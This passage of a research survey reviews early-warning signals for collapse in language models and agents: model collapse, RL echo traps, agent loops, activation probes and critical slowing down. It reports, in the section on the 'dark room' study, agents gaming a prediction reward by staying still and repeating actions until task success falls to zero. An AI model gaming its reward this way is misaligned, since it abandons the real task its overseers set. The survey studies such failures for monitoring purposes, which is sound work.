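Experiments on language models come closer to testing an early warning, because several report how long before a visible decline the first sign appeared. They cover models trained on their own text, models fine-tuned for a new task, and models trained with reinforcement learning to act over many steps. But most measure the diversity of a model's outputs (its next-word probabilities, the texts it writes or the rewards it earns) rather than the effective dimensionality of its activations, and one can fall while the other stays the same.

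### Training on a model's own text

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that model collapse erases rare content. According to later analyses cited in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), the effect's severity depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training.

Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, looked for signs that come before the visible damage. The main experiment trained a small transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and then trained each generation on a growing share of text from the one before. Zhang names three precursors. The first is a fall in predictive entropy, averaged over 2,000 fixed prompts. This entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words and close to zero when it is almost certain of one. The second is a fall in drift. Zhang averages the penultimate layer's activations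 over all the prompts, which gives one vector z for each generation g, and computes

drift = ‖z_g − z_(g−1)‖² / ‖z_(g−1)‖²

smoothed over several generations. Low drift means that this average has almost stopped moving. The third precursor is the loss of rare words, which appeared only in some settings.

Zhang dated the hidden decline from the first generation in which entropy was below half its initial value, using drift when entropy was ambiguous. Visible collapse began when perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts real text, exceeded five times its lowest value so far and never recovered. Over five runs, the median start was generation 4 for the hidden decline and generation 6 for the visible collapse, a lead of two generations. Zhang reports that the hidden decline came first in all five runs, but the published quartiles (4 to 6 for the hidden decline and 6 to 6 for the collapse)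 are possible only if at least one run had no lead.

A second experiment, with the older OpenAI model GPT-2, shows that the lead also depends on the late definition of collapse. Entropy did move first, falling from 3.48 to 2.64 over the first two generations while perplexity improved from 30.9 to 23.0. But by the time entropy crossed the halfway line at generation 4, perplexity had risen to 50.1, more than double its minimum. Perplexity did not pass the fivefold mark that defines collapse until generation 7. A much simpler alarm, set to go off when perplexity doubled from its minimum, would also have gone off at generation 4.

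Another GPT-2 run mixed 10% real text into each generation. Its entropy dropped below the halfway line at generations 2 and 3 and then recovered. Perplexity never exceeded 34.0 and ended at 29.7, slightly better than at the start. Zhang's criterion would therefore have raised a false alarm on this run.

Zhang also argues that a model becomes harder to repair before the damage is visible. To test this, Zhang retrained saved copies from one run for 400 steps on data that included 0.5% real text. Perplexity afterwards was 64 for the copy from generation 2, 57 for generation 4, 92 for generation 6 and 124 for generation 8. Repair became harder only after generation 4, and in the typical run visible collapse had begun by generation 6.

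An automatic controller that reduced the share of synthetic text as entropy fell prevented collapse in all five runs. A fixed share of 27%, the controller's average, did the same with slightly better final perplexity. A randomly shuffled version of the controller's schedule also prevented collapse. These comparisons suggest that using less synthetic text was enough, and that timing the reductions by entropy added little in this setting.

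None of the three precursors measures effective dimensionality. Entropy and rare words describe the model's outputs. Drift is computed from activations, but it tracks only their centre, which can stay still while the activations spread across fewer dimensions. Drift also falls when a healthy model finishes learning. Zhang leaves effective rank to future work.

### Sigma's bounds on the spectrum

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, do compute a spectrum for models trained on their own text. They pass each generated answer through a sentence encoder, a separate network with frozen weights that turns a text into a vector of m = 384 numbers. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix M, they form the Gram matrix G = MMᵀ, which resembles a covariance matrix without centring, and track the logarithm of its determinant:

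ln det G = Σ ln λᵢ

This sum is most sensitive to the directions with the least variance. For the eigenvalues 4, 3, 2 and 1, it is 3.18. If the smallest eigenvalue shrinks from 1 to 0.001, the sum drops to −3.73, while the participation ratio falls only from 3.33 to 2.79. The log-determinant can therefore reveal the loss of rare kinds of text long before most measures of effective dimensionality change much. Unlike them, it also falls when all the vectors shrink by the same factor.

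Sigma estimates the determinant from a sample of the texts. Gu and colleagues split G into an observed part G_A and an unobserved part G_B, and prove that

det G_A ≤ det G ≤ Π (λᵢ(G_A) + β)

where β is the largest eigenvalue of G_B. The lower bound holds because extra texts can never reduce an eigenvalue, and the upper bound because they can never raise one by more than β. Since β is unknown, the method replaces it with a worst case, the number of unseen texts times the largest squared length a vector may have. This gives a conservative monitor.

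A more sensitive monitor assumes that the unseen texts come from the same distribution as the sample. G then grows in proportion to the number of texts, and the quantity

ln det(G_A + δI) − m ln n_A

should stay constant for a healthy model, whatever the sample size n_A. The small constant δ keeps the logarithm finite if a direction disappears completely.

Gu and colleagues ran 50 generations in two ways. The sensitive monitor fell by 151 when every generation restarted from the same base model and only the text was recycled, and by 1,537 when each generation also inherited the previous one's weights. Averaged over 384 directions, these drops mean that the typical eigenvalue shrank to about two thirds of its original size in the restarted runs and to about 2% in the runs that inherited weights. The conservative monitor fell by 142 in the restarted runs but by only 2 in the runs that inherited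 weights, so it missed the more severe contraction almost entirely.

They write that the contraction often comes before visible repetition, but in their main results they do not compare its timing with a separate measure of text quality. The frozen encoder reads only finished text, so the spectrum describes how varied the answers are without using the activations of the model that wrote them.

### Fine-tuning and the shape of activations

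The Collapse Index, which Kalinowski (2026) proposed in *Monitoring Neural Training with Topology*, uses a model's own activations. The method treats the activation vectors of many inputs as points, joins each point to its nearest neighbours, and fills in the triangles and solids that the joined points enclose. It then counts the separate pieces, loops and hollow spaces in the resulting shape. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, it updates the shape only around the points that moved most.

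The index is a weighted sum. Fragility, which is high when the latest changes lie close to existing loops, has a weight of 0.4. Churn, the share of the structure's essential parts that changed since the last epoch, has a weight of 0.3, and the share of the computation that had to be redone has a weight of 0.15. The losses of pieces, loops and hollow spaces have weights of 0.05 each. The index therefore mainly measures how fast the arrangement of activations is changing, and it could rise while the activations were spreading out.

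Kalinowski fine-tuned three small language models to judge how similar two sentences are. In two of them, both sentence encoders, changes in the index came about 4 to 5 epochs before changes in performance on average, depending on the layer. A higher index was generally followed by worse performance, with average correlations between −0.06 and −0.58. In BERT, a general-purpose model, the average lead was about 3 epochs, but the correlations had the wrong sign, from +0.31 to +0.59, meaning that a rising index tended to come before better performance.

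Each of these leads is the delay at which the index correlated most strongly with performance, not the time between an alarm and a failure. Searching over several delays will usually find a lead even in data that has none, and it found one in BERT, where the signal was in the wrong direction. The delayed correlation was stronger than the simultaneous one in about 65% of the settings for the two encoders and 52% for BERT. Kalinowski set no alarm threshold and counted no false alarms.

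The same experiments include IsoScore, a true measure of effective dimensionality. It runs from 0, when a few directions hold all the variance, to 1, when the covariance eigenvalues are equal. IsoScore reacted about 1.4 epochs later than the Collapse Index. Kalinowski reports that IsoScore tended to rise as performance fell and takes this as a sign of collapse, yet by definition a higher IsoScore means that the activations use more directions. The rise may be genuine, since Zhaohui Wang (2026) found in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* that effective rank can rise as a language model deteriorates.

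*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) provides a clearer case of contraction. It tracked the effective rank of hidden-state covariance matrices while a language model learned to forecast time series. The rank declined moderately on time-series inputs as forecasts improved. It collapsed on text inputs, which the paper interprets as the model forgetting language. An alarm that monitored the model only on time-series inputs would have missed the collapse on text.

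### Echo traps and templates

The best-known evidence on agents comes from *RAGEN*, in which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on simple games. They used PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. The models' reasoning varied at first, but in several games it later settled into fixed phrases and performance collapsed. The researchers call this an echo trap.

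Reward spread, the standard deviation of the rewards from repeated attempts, often fell before the mean reward did. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a slippery grid, the spread dropped sharply at step 40 of PPO training, and the mean reward collapsed at step 90. In a gambling task, the spread reached its minimum near step 70, and the reward peaked near step 120. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the spread and mean reward fell together near step 10.

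The FrozenLake agent was performing almost perfectly when the spread fell, and success alone can lower it. If an attempt earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the spread is √(p(1 − p)). It is 0.5 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 0.22 for one that succeeds 95% of the time. An agent that masters its task can therefore trigger the same warning as one that is about to collapse.

Low reward spread may still contribute to the collapse. Training only on the half of the attempts with the most varied rewards prevented it in FrozenLake, and keeping three quarters delayed it from about step 100 to step 140. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. When every attempt at a task earns nearly the same reward, the rewards provide little basis for favoring one answer over another. In their analysis, the part of the gradient that comes from the task is at most a constant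 times the reward spread. Other parts of the training objective, which keep the model close to its starting point and its outputs varied, apply with equal strength to every task. When the task gradient is weak, they dominate and gradually erase the differences between the model's responses to different inputs.

*RAGEN-2* calls the resulting failure template collapse. The total diversity of the model's reasoning Z, over all inputs X, has two parts:

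H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z | X) is the entropy of the reasoning for a given input, which standard monitors track. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input. Suppose a model has eight stock paragraphs. If it picks one at random whatever the question, H(Z | X) is 3 bits and I(X; Z) is zero. If there are eight equally common questions and each always gets its own paragraph, H(Z | X) is zero and I(X; Z) is 3 bits. The two quantities add up to 3 bits in both cases, although the reasoning depends on the question only in the second.

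To estimate the mutual information, the researchers compute how probable each piece of reasoning would be under its own prompt and under every other prompt in the batch. They then measure how often it is most probable under its own prompt, which would happen 1.6% of the time by chance with 64 prompts. During training this rate fell well before task success did, while entropy stayed high. The researchers do not report how many training steps earlier it fell. Across runs with different settings, their best estimate of mutual information correlated with task success at 0.39, while entropy correlated at −0.11 to −0.14. The 0.39 correlation is useful but modest, and it does not test whether an alarm would work on individual runs. Dropping tasks whose rewards varied little raised the peak success of a 3-billion-parameter model in Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%.

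Entropy is still a popular warning sign. When entropy collapses, *Long-MDR* (2026), a training method for research agents that take more than 75 turns, returns to an earlier checkpoint and resumes with a lower learning rate and a stronger reward for varied outputs. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) supports the more sceptical view, with evidence that two training methods can keep entropy similarly high and still differ in how well they explore.

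### An alarm with a frozen rule

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Yu Wang (2026) tested an alarm under stricter conditions, on language model agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The agents earned a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. GRPO, the training algorithm, divides each reward's distance from the average for a group of attempts by the group's standard deviation, so the size of the extra reward hardly matters when every attempt fails. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.01 produce almost the same training signal as rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 10. The agents learned to make their surroundings predictable by staying in place and repeating actions. Their predictions became perfect, and their success rate fell to zero.

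The alarm goes off once output entropy has declined, prediction accuracy has reached 95%, and episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length. Wang chose the thresholds using four collapsed runs, then applied the rule once, without changing the thresholds, to 14 other runs. It detected all three collapses among them, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, and raised at most one false alarm in the 11 runs that stayed healthy.

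This is the strongest test of an alarm among these studies, but it measures lead time to the point where success stays near zero, not to the first decline. In an earlier run with the same size of model, success started to fall around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. A warning 13 steps before success settles near zero could therefore come well after the decline began. Wang never scored the rule on collapses that finished after the test date. The rule also does not cover a second kind of collapse, found in larger models that learned the predictions through an added loss term instead of a reward, because their episodes did not reach the maximum length.

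Entropy alone would have been a poor warning sign. In one healthy run, it fell to 0.04 just before success jumped from 28% to 59%. In the collapsed runs, entropy rose again afterwards, but the agents did not recover.

### What outputs reveal about activations

| Signal | Computed from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, Zhang | next-word probabilities | output diversity |
| Drift, Zhang | mean activation vector | movement of activations |
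| Log-determinant, Gu and colleagues | generated texts | output diversity |
| Collapse Index, Kalinowski | neighbouring activation vectors | topology and its rate of change |
| IsoScore, Kalinowski | covariance eigenvalues of activations | effective dimensionality |
| Effective rank, *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* | covariance eigenvalues of activations | effective dimensionality |
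| Reward spread, *RAGEN* | rewards of repeated attempts | reward diversity |
| Mutual information, *RAGEN-2* | probabilities of reasoning under different prompts | dependence of outputs on inputs |
| Frozen rule, Yu Wang | entropy, prediction accuracy, episode length | outputs and behaviour |

The signals that most clearly precede failure in *Silent Collapse*, *RAGEN* and the frozen-rule study come from outputs, rewards or behaviour. How they relate to effective dimensionality depends on how the network turns activations into outputs. A language model multiplies its last activation vector h by a weight matrix W to give each possible next word a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Larger gaps between scores make the model more certain. With two possible words and scores of 2 and 0, the entropy is 0.37. If all the activations triple in size, the scores become 6 and 0 and the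 entropy falls to 0.02, but the effective rank and the participation ratio stay the same, so a fall in entropy does not prove that effective dimensionality has shrunk.

A model's representations can also contract while its output entropy is high. If every input produces the same activation vector, the model gives the same probabilities every time, but these can still be spread over many words. The collapsed PPO actors on Atari, for example, gave nearly uniform action probabilities in every state.

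Mutual information is more closely tied to activations. If a model's reasoning depends on the prompt, its activations must differ between prompts, so high mutual information rules out a complete representation collapse. It doesn't show how many directions the differences occupy, because a single direction can distinguish many prompts. Low mutual information is harder to interpret, since a network may represent differences between prompts but fail to use them in its answers. Reward spread is the least informative about activations, because it also depends on task difficulty and on how the environment scores an attempt.

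Output diversity does not always shrink before a failure. In *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), collapse coincided with surges in the range of entropies across the model's responses.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) tracked RankMe through the later training stages of an 8-billion-parameter model. RankMe rose while the model learned from example answers and from pairs of better and worse answers. It fell steadily during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, and the paper links this fall to less varied solutions and a smaller benefit from many attempts at the same problem. Activations and outputs can therefore both become less varied during reinforcement learning. But this training stage did what its developers wanted, so the result does not show that RankMe would fall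 before a failure.

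## The case from agents in the middle of a task

In the middle of a task, an agent's weights are fixed, and it often fails by getting stuck in a loop. An agent that keeps returning to the same situation should also keep returning to the same hidden states, so its activations should vary along fewer directions. If this happens well before the agent runs out of time, a fall in effective dimensionality would give warning of failure.

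### A loop as a low-dimensional path

*DeLoop* (2026) counts an agent as looping only when it repeats an earlier tool call with identical arguments and gets the same result. In one example, an agent counting clusters of servers on a grid searched three times for an unvisited server. It never marked the server it had found, so each search returned the same coordinates.

Such loops can sustain themselves. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a language model tried to open a puzzle box with movable joints. A failed move left the box unchanged, so the model saw the same state again, with no new information to prompt a different move. Randomly flipping the observed states with 40% probability made repetitive sequences about 26% less likely.

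To look for a loop in the activations, a monitor can record one hidden-state vector h per step, always from the same layer, and compute the covariance C over the last W steps. The windowed participation ratio is then

PR = (tr C)² / tr(C²)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This equals the earlier formula but avoids computing the eigenvalues. A loop through p distinct states leaves at most p − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so once the loop fills the window the ratio cannot exceed p − 1, however wide the layer is.

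In a hypothetical example, the window holds 20 steps, and every new hidden state is perpendicular to all earlier ones and has the same length. The agent then enters a loop of four new states.

| Steps spent in the loop | Participation ratio over the last 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0 |
| 4 | 19.0 |
| 8 | 13.5 |
| 12 | 8.5 |
| 16 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 3.0 |

An alarm set at a participation ratio of 9 would go off at the twelfth step, when the agent has gone round the loop three times. A program that compared each tool call with earlier ones would detect the repetition at the fifth step. For exact loops, the participation ratio is slower than a text comparison and takes more compute. It could be worth the extra compute if an agent repeats itself in different words, because the text comparison would then fail while the hidden states would still return to nearly the same places.

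A shorter window reacts sooner but gives a noisier estimate. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) found this trade-off with a different signal, the uncertainty of a robot's controller. Scores from a single step predicted failure poorly, and longer windows improved accuracy but in most cases delayed the alarm.

Even under these ideal conditions, the participation ratio can miss a loop or be low when there is no loop. A loop of 20 states fills the window without repeating, so the ratio stays at 19. Hidden states that drift steadily along a straight line have a ratio of 1, although the agent never returns to an earlier state.

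### AAM-V1, the direct proposal

Artsybashev built this idea into AAM-V1 (2026), a design for software that monitors running agents. Artsybashev hypothesizes that "trajectory dimensional collapse" in an agent's latent state space gives early warning of recurrent failure. AAM-V1 tracks the participation ratio alongside recurrence determinism and spatial mobility. In the study of dynamical systems, recurrence determinism usually means the share of returns to earlier states that belong to longer repeated sequences, so it could help distinguish a loop from a steady drift.

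Artsybashev replayed old logs from software-engineering agents, robot planners and simulated swarms, and reports a measurable gain in how far ahead the method predicts failure. The abstract does not give the size of the gain, the number of runs or the rate of false alarms. It also does not specify which vectors the participation ratio describes. Logs of software agents usually hold text and commands, so the "latent state space" may not consist of a network's activations.

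AAM-V1 states the hypothesis clearly but adds little evidence for it. There appears to be no stronger published test of a windowed participation ratio on running agents, so the case depends on related measurements.

### What repetition does inside a language model

The closest evidence comes from ordinary text generation. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, argue that when a model starts to repeat itself, its internal path has become confined to a low-dimensional region. They measure the correlation dimension, which depends on how the share C(ε) of pairs of points closer than a distance ε grows with ε:

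C(ε) ∝ ε^d

For points along a line, doubling ε roughly doubles the share, so d is 1. For points spread over a surface, it quadruples the share, so d is 2. In an exact loop, the same few points recur, so the share stops changing at small distances and d falls to 0.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii gave a small language model the first 1,000 tokens of an encyclopedia article on Heidegger and let it continue. At lower temperatures, which make the choice of words less random, loops became more common and the correlation dimension fell. In one run they plotted, the dimension was stable during normal writing and dropped sharply at the collapse. The share of distinct word pairs fell only after the repetition had become explicit.

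They also damped the most persistent directions in the model's value cache, which holds the vectors through which earlier tokens influence later ones. At a temperature of 0.7, this raised the share of texts whose correlation dimension stayed above 8 from 8% to 56%. Damping randomly chosen directions worked less well. These results suggest that a few self-reinforcing directions help sustain the collapse.

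The support for an early warning is less direct. Du and Tanaka-Ishii compute the correlation dimension from vectors of next-word log-probabilities, which are outputs, not internal representations. It is a measure of intrinsic dimension, unlike the participation ratio. They report no lead time, and their experiments involve no agent or task that could fail. Healthy activity can also look low-dimensional. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), the last-layer hidden states of a model reasoning step by step had a correlation dimension orders of magnitude below their 1,536 components. An alarm would therefore have to look for a fall from a model's normal level.

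In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) examined hidden states in models that write out long chains of reasoning. They compared the activations of the same token, such as the "But" that opens a sentence, from one round of a loop to the next. As the loop continued, the activation vectors came to point in nearly the same direction (their cosine similarity rose to nearly 1), and their lengths converged. This is what we would expect if representations occupy fewer dimensions once a loop has begun.

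Duan and colleagues also found a change that came before the loop, which matters more for an early warning. They averaged the last layer's hidden states over each sentence and sorted the averages into 200 clusters. The reasoning began to cycle through the same clusters while its sentences still differed in wording, and the text began to repeat verbatim only later. A windowed participation ratio might detect this cycling before a text comparison could, but they did not compute one.

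Instead, they trained a linear classifier to tell looping states from normal ones. With a score xᵢ for each sentence, they accumulated the evidence as

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

where r is the average score on normal text. The alarm goes off when S stays above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models it caught 64–76% of loops early, on average 37 to 51 sentences before the repetition, with false alarms on 24–34% of the normal runs.

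That is a long lead time, but false alarms would outnumber correct ones where loops are rare. One of the models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, looped on 2.5% of questions in a broad test of graduate-level knowledge. If the alarm's detection and false-alarm rates for that model were the same on this test, 1,000 questions would produce 19 correct alarms and about 330 false ones.

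Looping also does not always lead to failure. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counted a step as repeated when an agent took the same action in the same state for at least the third time. In ALFWorld's household tasks, 44 of 134 runs contained such steps, and 14 of those 44 succeeded. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) found a loop or a departure from the expected path in 51% of 1,294 successful runs by agents that operate graphical interfaces.

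*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) found that failed runs of coding agents contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as many loops as successful ones. But in WebArena, a set of web-navigation tasks, failed runs contained only 0.65 times as many, apparently because successful agents explored more. Treating loops as a sign of failure would therefore be misleading in WebArena, even if a detector identified them perfectly.

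### Agreement between repeated runs

Another form of contraction can occur across several attempts at the same task. Mehta and Datta (2026) call it representational commitment in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*. They worry that an agent may settle on one reading of the evidence early and defend it for the rest of the run.

The researchers ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that require searching for and combining documents. At every step, they recorded the hidden state of the last token and averaged the cosine similarity of these states over all pairs of runs. They then compared this similarity with how much the number of steps varied between the finished runs.

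At step 4, questions with more similar hidden states had less variable runs, with a correlation of −0.35 in a middle layer. The strongest step-4 correlations in two other models were −0.65 and −0.36. On a second set of questions, Llama's correlation reached −0.83 at step 3. A monitor given only three partial runs per question could separate the more variable questions from the more consistent ones with an average AUC of 0.81.

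Consistent answers were not necessarily correct. Questions that the agent usually answered correctly and questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer had similar average similarities, 0.90 and 0.93, a difference that could be due to chance. Probes for predicting from the hidden states whether a single run would be correct had AUCs of only 0.34 to 0.56. The link between similarity and consistency also disappeared on the harder half of the questions, where the correlation was −0.02.

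Much of the effect arises because runs that retrieve the same documents have similar inputs, and therefore similar hidden states and similar behaviour. The overlap between the retrieved texts predicted consistency better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. After Mehta and Datta controlled for this overlap, the contribution of the hidden states was no longer distinguishable from zero.

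Cosine similarity does not measure effective dimensionality. Ten vectors can share a component so large that every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.99, yet still vary equally in nine directions. Their participation ratio is then 9, the maximum for ten centred vectors. The study shows that an agent's hidden states can settle before it finishes the task, but not that they use fewer directions or that settling leads to failure.

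### Probes that predict failure

The best numerical results come from trained probes. A linear probe scores a hidden state by multiplying each component by a weight and adding up the products. Researchers fit the weights using recorded runs with known outcomes.

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) attached such probes to OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter network that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. They kept its weights frozen. Covering part of the simulated camera image with a black rectangle reduced its success rate from 57% to 17%.

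Within the failed runs, a probe on layer 16 separated the last 15 steps before a failure from earlier steps with an AUC of 0.972. This AUC doesn't measure how well the probe separates failing runs from successful ones. For comparison, the variation in the robot's actions when the image changed slightly had an AUC of 0.496, which is about chance.

The test favoured the probe because the runs used for fitting and testing shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise familiar scenes or a late stage of the task. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUC fell to 0.689. With unaltered images, the robot succeeds in more than half of episodes, but the alarm went off 3.32 times per episode on average, so an operator would soon learn to ignore it.

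Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, predicted the outcome of whole runs so that a system could stop hopeless ones and save computation. They trained a separate probe for each round of interaction, using the hidden state at the end of the agent's action, and tested the probes on tasks that were not in the training data. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the AUC for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, rose from 0.591 in round 1 to 0.896 in round 3, counting only the runs still going at each round. In TextCraft, a game about crafting items, a probe on a larger model already reached 0.86 in round 1.

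Ruan and colleagues placed a possible stopping point at each of the first six rounds. They set the thresholds jointly, because a successful run has to pass each one. When the target was to keep 90% of successful runs, the WebShop system saved 54.9% of the generated tokens.

They also tested whether the activations were needed. At a stricter target of 95%, a version using only observable features, such as word probabilities, text length and error messages, saved 9.9% of the tokens in WebShop, compared with 41.6% for the version with access to activations. Adding the observable features to the probe did not increase the savings. This is good evidence that activations contain early information about failure that these simple features miss, although some of that information may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than problems in the particular run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level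 Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines this confound.

None of this shows that dimensionality shrinks. A linear probe measures where a hidden state lies along one learned direction, whereas the participation ratio measures roughly how many directions a set of states varies in. Suppose the states of successful and failing runs both have variance 1 in each of 100 directions, but their averages lie 3 units apart. A linear probe would separate them with an AUC of 0.98, even though each group has a participation ratio of 100.

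Dimensionality can also shrink without a linear probe detecting it. If the two groups are Gaussian with the same mean, but the failing runs vary along only 10 of the 100 directions, their participation ratio is 10 and a linear probe does no better than chance. A successful probe therefore doesn't show whether dimensionality shrank, grew or stayed the same.

A few directions can even hold useful information about success. Hayes (2026) trained small networks to forage on a 7 × 7 grid while avoiding threats and managing their energy (*Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*). Early internal states predicted later success with an AUC of up to 0.802, and projecting them onto fewer directions preserved information relevant to behaviour.

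The recorded activations would allow a direct test, but the windows would be very short. With one vector per round, a WebShop run has three vectors by round 3, and their participation ratio cannot exceed 2. To compete with the probe that early, a dimensionality measure would have to use the many tokens within each round, so it would partly measure how varied the text is.

### Losing track of the world

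An agent may also fail because it acts on a false picture of its surroundings. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, tested whether the picture or the actions break down first. Their agents worked through simulated puzzles, navigation problems and chains of tool calls while keeping a written record of the world's current state. After each step, the researchers compared this record with the true state in the simulator.

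The picture counted as lost at the first step where the average agreement over a short window fell below one half, and behaviour counted as failing at the first invalid action. In six combinations of environment and model, the picture failed first in 71–78% of the collapsed runs, with a median lead of two steps. The two failures came at the same step in 22–26%, and the invalid action came first in at most 3%. In the puzzles, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5's average agreement fell from 84% three steps before the first invalid action to 39% at that action.

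This is clearer evidence about the order of events than the probe studies offer, and an invalid action may itself come before the task is lost. But the analysis covers only runs that collapsed, so it can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate. The method also requires the true state of the world, which an operator rarely has outside a simulator.

Song and Cai measured the accuracy of a text, not the dimensionality of activations. An agent that is wrong about which room a key is in may represent as many facts as before, in as many directions. The result would support the contraction hypothesis only if the dimensionality of the hidden states also fell as the text became less accurate.

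### Signals from actions alone

Some monitors need no access to activations. The simplest counts how often an agent has recently used each tool and computes the entropy of the tools' shares. If an agent goes from using four tools equally often to using only two equally often, the entropy falls from 1.39 to 0.69 nats.

*Tool-Entropy Collapse* (2026), a working paper from the OpenInterpretability project, applied this to coding agents that kept going without ever declaring the task finished. A probe on the activations of Qwen3.6-27B had wrongly predicted success for these runs. Their median tool entropy was about 0.41 times that of successful runs, and a detector based on it caught 70% of them with 5% false positives. But the main data set had only 20 cases, so a single case could shift the detection rate by at least five percentage points. The fall in entropy also appeared in larger collections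 of runs by Llama-70B and GPT-5, but not in a collection covering more than 15 other families of tasks.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, use almost the same quantity but treat high values as the warning. Their alarm for a "meltdown" goes off when tool entropy over a five-step window is high and has risen sharply, which they interpret as disorganised behaviour. They tuned the thresholds on hand-labelled runs. Their description of a meltdown includes repeating the same tool calls, but an agent that repeats a single call has zero entropy and would not trigger the alarm.

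*Last Step Matters* (2026) found that measures of a model's uncertainty, another signal from outputs, predicted failure poorly in the middle of long tasks and clearly separated successful runs from failed ones only near the end. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so low confidence halfway through did not mean that the run would fail.

Tool entropy and effective dimensionality can change independently. An agent that reads 20 different files with the same tool has a tool entropy of zero, although its hidden states may differ widely from file to file. An agent that cycles through four tools in a fixed order has the maximum entropy for four tools, even if its hidden states repeat exactly and their participation ratio is 3. A narrowing set of tools may therefore be a useful warning in some coding tasks, but it cannot replace measuring the activations.

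## The view from complex systems: critical slowing down

Research on complex systems offers a general reason why a network would lose dimensions before it fails, which the evidence from running agents does not. Lakes, fisheries and ocean currents can stay much the same for decades and then shift abruptly to a different state. Theory predicts that before many such shifts, the system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. If recovery slows in only one of the system's many directions, fluctuations become concentrated in that direction and effective dimensionality falls. Contraction would then be a side effect of the slow recovery, which would be the real warning sign.

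### Recovery near a tipping point

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small change in conditions sends a system into a different state. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* gives the collapse of fisheries and the die-off of coral reefs as examples. In a shallow lake, nutrients can build up for years while the water stays clear, until cyanobacteria take over and make it cloudy. Lowering the nutrients to their previous level does not immediately clear the water, a dependence on the past called hysteresis.

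A marble in a bowl shows why recovery slows down. In a steep bowl, the marble rolls back quickly after a knock. If the bowl gradually flattens, the marble takes longer to return, and the same knocks carry it further from the centre.

The mathematics starts from x, the system's distance from its resting state. Close to that state, the restoring pull is roughly proportional to x:

dx = −a x dt + σ dW

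Here a is the recovery rate, σ is the strength of the noise, and dW is a random kick with variance dt. Without noise, x shrinks as exp(−at), so a disturbance falls to 37% of its initial size after time 1/a.

With noise, the variance V settles where two effects balance. In each short interval dt, the pull removes 2aV dt of variance and the noise adds σ² dt. Setting the two equal gives

V = σ² / 2a

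The autocorrelation measures how closely x resembles its own value an interval D earlier. After that interval, exp(−aD) of the original displacement remains, and the rest of x comes from new, independent noise. Therefore

autocorrelation = exp(−aD)

The variance and autocorrelation both rise as the recovery rate a approaches zero. With σ = 1 and D = 1, lowering a from 1 to 0.1 raises the variance from 0.5 to 5 and the autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.90.

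Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues presented these as general warning signs in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009). Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues turned them into a practical routine in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (2012). They remove the slow trend from a record, compute the indicators in a rolling window half as long as the record, and use a rank correlation to check whether the indicators rise over time. They also describe flickering, in which strong disturbances push a system back and forth between two states before it shifts permanently. Flickering also raises the variance.

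The standard model of an abrupt shift is the saddle-node bifurcation, also called a fold, in which a stable resting state meets an unstable one and both disappear. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, write its simplest form as

dx = −(x² + λ) dt + σ dW

where λ is negative and slowly rises towards zero, the tipping point. The stable state lies at x = √|λ| and has a recovery rate of 2√|λ|, so the variance is σ²/(4√|λ|). To double the variance, the system has to cover three quarters of the remaining distance to the threshold. Most of the increase therefore comes late.

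A rising trend in variance alone is weak evidence of an approaching tipping point. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) shows that slowly growing noise can produce a strong upward trend without one. Masuda's method fits the variance with both a straight line and a curve that shoots up at some future threshold, and raises an alarm only if the curve fits clearly better. In 100 simulations of a system with two stable states, the alarm always came before the threshold, but the estimates of the threshold's position were only moderately accurate. Each simulation provided up to 50 variance estimates, each calculated from 100 samples.

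### From slow recovery to fewer dimensions

A system with many variables has many modes, which are patterns of activity that each decay at their own rate, called the recovery rate. When one changing condition drives the system towards a tipping point, usually just one of these rates approaches zero.

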